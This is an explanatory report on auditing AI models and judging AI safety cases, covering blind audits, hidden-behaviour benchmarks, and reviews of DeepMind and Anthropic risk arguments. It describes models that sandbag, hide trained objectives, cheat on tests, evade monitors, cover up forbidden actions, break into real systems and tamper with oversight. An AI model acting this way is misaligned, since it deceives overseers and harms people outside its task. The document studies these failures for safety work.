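Examining a model's parts is a useful check on "unlearning", which means training a model to forget dangerous knowledge. A model can fail a test of that knowledge whether the knowledge has been removed or only hidden. Shone and Dunlap took models that had supposedly forgotten facts useful for hacking and compared their neurons with those of the original version. They concluded that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

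### Blind audits

A fault is much easier to find when you know what it is. In a blind audit, one team trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and another team tries to discover it without being told what to look for.

In a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, a model had learned to exploit flaws in how its training scored its answers, and to conceal this. Three of four teams discovered the hidden objective. The fourth was the only team without access to the model's internals and training data. This is limited evidence for the value of access to internals, because there were only four teams and the training data may have helped the successful ones as much as the internals did.

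Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, ran a harder test. One team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging and three were honest, but two of the honest ones had odd habits intended to look suspicious. In the first stage, a second team spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and using deception probes. In the second stage, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models.

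The team's estimate counted as correct if it put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for a model that was sandbagging, or at 50% or less for one that was not.

| Model | What it really did | Estimate without training | Estimate with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with many double negatives | 92% | 92% |
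| Maple | Honest, but switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The team was right about one model in the first stage and two in the second. It would have been right three times if it had called every model honest. After the first stage, the team reported that Cedar, one of the two sandbaggers, was the only model fit for release.

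Cedar was hard to catch because it had learned to imitate a real, weaker model, down to the probability of each next word. It therefore made the mistakes a genuinely weak model would make. The deception probes pointed to sandbagging in one of the models and would have improved the team's estimates. But they also gave false alarms, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

Training worked better. A single correct example from a test was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbagging models. The team ran out of time before trying this on the hacking challenges, where it would probably have caught Oak. Training on other tasks did not work. Training on examples from the test sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a rise did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train a model on examples from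 the test before measuring its abilities, because this removes any sandbagging without anyone having to decide whether there was any.

The rules favoured internal methods in one respect, because the first team could train its models to fool methods that read outputs but not methods that examine activations. The hidden abilities may also have been unusually easy to recover, because the sandbagging came from simple training to underperform unless a password was present. They might be harder to recover if the sandbagging served the model's own goals.

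### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

People can't repeat a blind audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 14 behaviours into copies of one language model. For example, some copies flattered every user, and others subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or invented documents that described the model as behaving that way. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models in all.

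The agent, which used the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each audit, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Extra tool | Kind of access | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| None, only ordinary chat | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
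| Starting the model's answer for it, with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Records from Petri, an automatic testing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to encourage honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues a piece of plain text instead of replying as an assistant. The helper model wrote many varied prompts for the agent. Without the helper model, the first three of these tools were no better than ordinary chat, largely because the agent used them badly. The agent never tried text completion in two-thirds of the audits where it was available.

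White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had weaker training against confessing. Text completion with a helper did better on this group, reaching 86.6%. On models with stronger training against confessing, the white-box tools made the results slightly worse on average.

Sparse autoencoders clearly helped in one case, where a model was sceptical of AI regulation but only when someone asked about specific laws. The agent discovered this in one of 16 audits using ordinary chat. With an autoencoder, it saw features related to regulation and criticism of governments, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in eight audits. It succeeded in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

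Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. No white-box tool helped find this. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then checked how the model treated people from different companies and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, depending on how the model had learned it.

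Sometimes a tool found the right evidence but the agent failed to use it. One model, for example, cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The autoencoder found features related to the format of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never tested for cheating.

These results don't show that black-box methods are better in general. Text completion suits models that learned their behaviour from documents, because such a model may continue a document that describes the behaviour. Developers can't count on the training documents to describe a real fault. On the hardest group of models, which had learned from conversations and had stronger training against confessing, no tool of either kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

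The benchmark may favour internal methods in other ways. Training a model for one narrow behaviour can leave clear traces in its activations, whereas a fault that develops gradually over a long training run may be harder to see. A more capable agent might also make better use of every tool.

Some later tools look more promising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents given written descriptions of activations did better than agents using older methods at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing its training data. Shone and Dunlap found that examining neurons also helps an auditor discover hidden behaviours. They compared each model with its version from before the extra training, but an outside auditor may not have that earlier version.

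### The case for black-box testing

Cen and Alur consider black-box access the minimum for a useful audit, because it provides evidence about the system people will use. Other information can be misleading. For example, the same training data can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness, depending on choices such as the training method. An auditor who finds biased data has reason for concern but does not know how the finished model behaves.

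Black-box tests have practical advantages too. An auditor can use the same test on different systems and repeat it after the developer changes the design. The developer doesn't have to reveal trade secrets. Testing a company's human recruiters this way would be slow, and they could hide their prejudices while an auditor was watching. Cen and Alur argue that an AI system, by contrast, is easy to query repeatedly and that the results are guaranteed to match how it would behave in practice.

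That guarantee is too strong for a model that can recognise tests. Cen and Alur list manipulation-proof audits as future work.

Their argument is strongest where the question is only about results. A New York City law requires companies that use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias. The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio of the two rates is 0.7, however the tool works internally. An auditor needs a realistic sample of applicants to calculate this, but does not need probes.

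How much more access an auditor needs may depend on whether the auditor or the company has the burden of proof. If the law presumes that a system complies until an auditor shows otherwise, the company benefits from revealing as little as possible. But if the company has to prove compliance, it has a reason to open its system to auditors. Cen and Alur also accept that black-box tests can't reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. For example, Facebook once gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as "likes" when choosing posts, which spread more emotional content. Cen and Alur suggest that an early audit of this design choice might have made the company reconsider it.

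*AuditBench* found that the best ways of questioning a model revealed more hidden behaviours than any method of looking inside it. This gives some support to the view that when time is limited, it is reasonable for an auditor to try more varied prompts first.

### Why developers still look inside

Research on the internals of models, known as interpretability, has become less ambitious. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained that their team had stopped trying to understand networks completely. They now choose specific safety problems and measure whether their methods help. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now focuses on work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

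In a November 2026 survey of the field, Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural tests handle badly. They also warn that a partial or wrong explanation of a model can create false confidence.

Lindsey argues that examining a model's internals is becoming more urgent. Many safety checks rely on reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and newer models can do more of that reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

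Anthropic also uses interpretability to investigate failures that have already happened. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. In such cases, investigators want to know why the model acted as it did, and its outputs may not show this.

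## What behavioural evidence supports in an AI safety case

A company that wants to use or release an AI model has to decide whether it is safe enough, and test results alone are not enough to decide this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have written safety cases for decades, and AI companies have recently begun to publish similar arguments. An early example, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the risk of the company's models acting in ways that contribute to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible.

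### From "no failure seen" to "safe enough"

The author of a safety case starts with a claim about the whole system, divides it into smaller claims and supports each of those with evidence. Suppose the claim is that a thermostat will keep the pipes in an empty house from freezing, and the evidence is 3,000 simulated winter nights without a failure. The tester can then say with 95% confidence that the thermostat fails on fewer than one such night in 1,000. To conclude that it is safe enough, the tester must also accept that:

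- the simulated nights resemble real ones;
- somebody would have noticed a failure;
- the maker sells the same thermostat that the tester tried;
- the thermostat works the same way when nobody is testing it;
- one failure in 1,000 nights is rare enough, given what a burst pipe costs.

Each of these premises needs its own evidence, which is often hard to get for an AI model. Another 3,000 passes would not support any of them.

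Failures can be hard to notice even in test records, so a single search can give a falsely reassuring count. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search had missed a set of records containing a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

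A test can also measure the wrong thing. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. Such a model would do well on a test that counts refusals, but it would fail people in a crisis.

### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. They did not try to prove that Gemini 2.5 Pro had good aims. They argued that it could not cause severe harm even if its aims were bad:

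1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and how people are using and monitoring it.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Therefore it could not cause severe harm.

The logic is valid because a model that needs both abilities will fail if it lacks either one. DeepMind supported the first premise partly by comparing models with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill.

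The evidence for the second premise came from five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model had to cover up what it had done, and in another it had to word forbidden content so that a monitor would not detect it. Most of the awareness tests checked whether the model noticed that it could finish a task only by changing a configuration file.

In an argument of this form, each set of tests is a backup for the other, but a model that deliberately did badly could make both give wrong results, just as damp can disable both of a thermostat's sensors. If DeepMind had a 10% chance of being wrong about each ability, it would be wrong about both 1% of the time if the two mistakes were independent, and more often if one cause could produce both.

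### What the external reviewers found

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examined this argument using methods from other safety-critical industries. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months (about four person-months in total). They first read DeepMind's paper separately and wrote down their doubts. They then drew up their own description of the system, looked for ways it could cause severe harm, weighed the evidence and developed three counter-cases, which are arguments that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion.

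They disputed the first premise with examples of severe harm that involved no stealth, including the CrowdStrike outage and a 2012 accident at the trading firm Knight Capital. Knight's faulty software sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

These examples are weaker than they look. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both events were also accidents, while most of DeepMind's paper is about scheming. However, the main claim in DeepMind's diagram doesn't mention scheming, and the reviewers understood that the omission was intentional. DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming, and the CrowdStrike outage does count against that assumption.

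For the second premise, the reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if the model lacked an ability than if it had it. Suppose a model without situational awareness has a 95% chance of failing the tests, and a model with it has a 60% chance, perhaps because it uses tools badly. An evaluator who was 50% sure that the model lacked awareness should be only 61% sure after it fails. Barrett and colleagues did not publish numbers like these because they found them too subjective. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did not reliably show the two abilities in these tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use.

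One reason was that nine of the 11 awareness tests were variations on the configuration-file task, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Another was that only two of the five stealth tests provided meaningful support. In one of the other three, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being caught.

The tests also mainly covered the language model, one of 11 components in the reviewers' description of the system. In use, a model may have memory, tools and background documents. These could give it information about its situation that it lacked in the tests, or let it cause harm through a series of steps that each look harmless.

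### Two circular arguments

Barrett and colleagues also object that the safety case assumes what it is supposed to prove. A model with even modest situational awareness might recognise a test for it and do badly on purpose. A low score therefore shows that the model lacks situational awareness only if we assume it isn't aware enough to fake the score. The argument is meant to hold even for a misaligned model, so DeepMind can't reply that the model has no reason to cheat.

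Evidence from outside these tests could avoid the circular reasoning. For example, DeepMind could have added noise to the model or trained it on a few correct answers, which can expose hidden abilities. According to the reviewers, DeepMind used no such technique.

The other circle involves the safeguards. If employees use Gemini to write the code for monitoring and testing AI models, a misaligned version could slightly loosen the scoring of a safety test, and a more capable successor might pass the weakened test months later. The reviewers rate the plausibility of this as low to moderate, but increasing. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that Anthropic described a similar risk in its October 2026 stock-market filing. The company said that AI models, including its own, had tried to interfere with systems for evaluating or overseeing models, and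 that its monitoring did not cover every deployment.

DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review and could comment on a draft. It had already acknowledged many of the weaknesses in its paper, including possible sandbagging, unreliable comparisons with humans and the chance that companies will supervise AI less closely than they supervise employees.

Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had written it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a release decision, which may be too strict for an exploratory paper. They describe the gaps as typical of the field.

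### Is one in a billion a fair demand?

Better tests would still not have satisfied the reviewers, who argue that safety assurance for systems that could cause severe harm typically requires a failure probability of about 10⁻⁹, and that no known method can demonstrate this through black-box testing alone. The very long test times calculated for flight-control software support the second claim.

The first point is more debatable. The figure applies to each hour of flight in civil aviation, but the reviewers don't say which unit it should apply to for an AI model. A reasonable target depends on how often people use the model and what else could prevent the harm.

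Suppose a company accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of severe harm per year, and its staff give a model 10 million tasks a year. If every serious failure led to severe harm, the acceptable rate would be one serious failure in 10 billion tasks. If independent safeguards stopped all but one in 10,000 of these failures, the acceptable rate would rise to one in a million. Three million tests without a serious failure would show with 95% confidence that the model met this limit, provided the tests were realistic and the model could not tell it was being tested.

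So it is not fair to require 10⁻⁹ of every model regardless of its use. Even the Sizewell B reactor's protection software had a target of one failure in 10,000 demands.

But the reviewers' objection doesn't depend on the exact figure. DeepMind relied almost entirely on behavioural tests, whereas aircraft makers also use evidence about the design and its development. DeepMind could have argued for a less demanding target because oversight would stop most failures, but it described that oversight only in general terms and gave no evidence of how well it works.

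### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes a broader argument than DeepMind's. Its section on misalignment makes eight main claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely to extend throughout a model's behaviour, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low. In February it had rated the risk as very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

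In October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic itself says that its models may recognise tests more often, or have stronger covert abilities, than it believes. In either case, the tests could give reassuring results even if the risk were higher.

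Someone can consistently accept Anthropic's conclusion and doubt its methods, because the model's limited capabilities can be a separate reason for confidence. That reason will disappear as models become more capable, and Anthropic will have to rely more on the safeguards and alignment evidence that METR found less convincing.

In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on a different part of Anthropic's previous report, about the risks of AI automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the evidence in the report did not establish it.

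### Tests that changed decisions

Companies act on behavioural tests, especially when a model fails. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said that the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

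Holding back a model based on behavioural tests requires fewer extra assumptions than releasing one. If a model deceives people in a realistic test, the company has reason to hold it back even if it can't tell how often this would happen in use.

Other failures have also had consequences:

- The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer allows internet access as standard in such tests.
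- OpenAI said in August that it would slow its model development after an agent it was testing hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, as X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported.
- OpenAI took an internal model offline to build new safeguards after it misbehaved in use inside the company. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praises the decision but doubts that monitoring will contain such models for long if the underlying misalignment remains.

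Test scores can also help to compare models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often think about being in a test. Contrary to what OpenAI expected, these models obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. But the models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. A developer could therefore use such a test to check whether a new model is worse than the last one, but not to estimate how often it will misbehave.

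OpenAI runs fixed tests, monitors real use, and uses AI agents to search for ways to make a model misbehave. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost data. OpenAI plans to make this kind of search a core source of evidence in its safety cases. The search may find faults that fixed tests miss, but if it finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how thorough the search was.

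### Guarding the AI part

Some safety engineers would rely less on the AI model for safety and more on the system around it. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue for "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI". Bloomfield also took part in the DeepMind review, which used a framework he and Rushby had developed, so the two papers are not independent.

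In this approach, engineers begin with a particular use, identify the possible harms and work out how reliable the whole system has to be. They treat the AI as an untrusted black box and surround it with components that can check its output or overrule it. Where possible, these components are ordinary programs whose workings engineers understand.

Suppose an AI model sets the heating in an empty house, and the owner accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of frozen pipes each winter. To show by testing that the model is this reliable, its maker would need about 30,000 simulated winters without a failure. The maker could instead add a simple frost guard with its own sensor, which turns the heater on below 5 °C. If the guard fails no more than once in 100 times it is needed, the model can fail in one winter out of 100. About 300 simulated winters without a failure would show that. The guard would also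 need its own tests, and it must not tend to fail in the same winters as the model.

The frost guard's check is easy because it only involves a temperature. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that checking gets harder when AI does more of the work. A guard for a self-driving car may need AI to recognise what is on the road. For a general-purpose assistant, even specifying a correct answer is difficult, and some harms occur when the assistant does what a malicious user wants.

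They therefore accept that some checkers will also use AI, but say these should be diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor. Demonstrating that reliability raises the same problems as testing any other black box. It may still be easier than testing the whole assistant, because a checker can have a much narrower task, such as deciding whether an agent is about to delete a file without permission.

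Bloomfield and Rushby also call the alignment of opaque models intractable and describe artificial general intelligence as remote. The second judgement looks much less plausible now, because the model that OpenAI took offline had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. Guards now have to withstand models that can find unexpected ways around restrictions, so alignment still matters even in a well-designed system.

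### What evaluators can see

An outside reviewer needs enough information about the model and its safeguards to test the premises of a safety case. The three reviews took place under very different conditions.

| Review | Material available | Developer's rights before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues, on DeepMind | Published documents and a clarification of the main claim | To comment on a draft |
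| Jurkovic and colleagues, on misalignment at Anthropic | Anthropic's internal risk report | To veto or redact the review; Anthropic made no redactions |
| METR, on automated research at Anthropic | A private version of the risk report and extensive other non-public data | To redact non-public information |

The last of these is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the missing information. But readers cannot check everything. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions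 about risk.

Evaluators get most of this access through agreements with the companies, and the law gives them few rights to it. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, in certain circumstances. The Commission can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The article does not specifically mention a model's weights or activations, and it does not give outside evaluators a general right to examine models.

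California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk, but it does not require them to let evaluators examine a model's internals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stronger US legislation that would require outside testing and place evaluators inside the leading AI companies.
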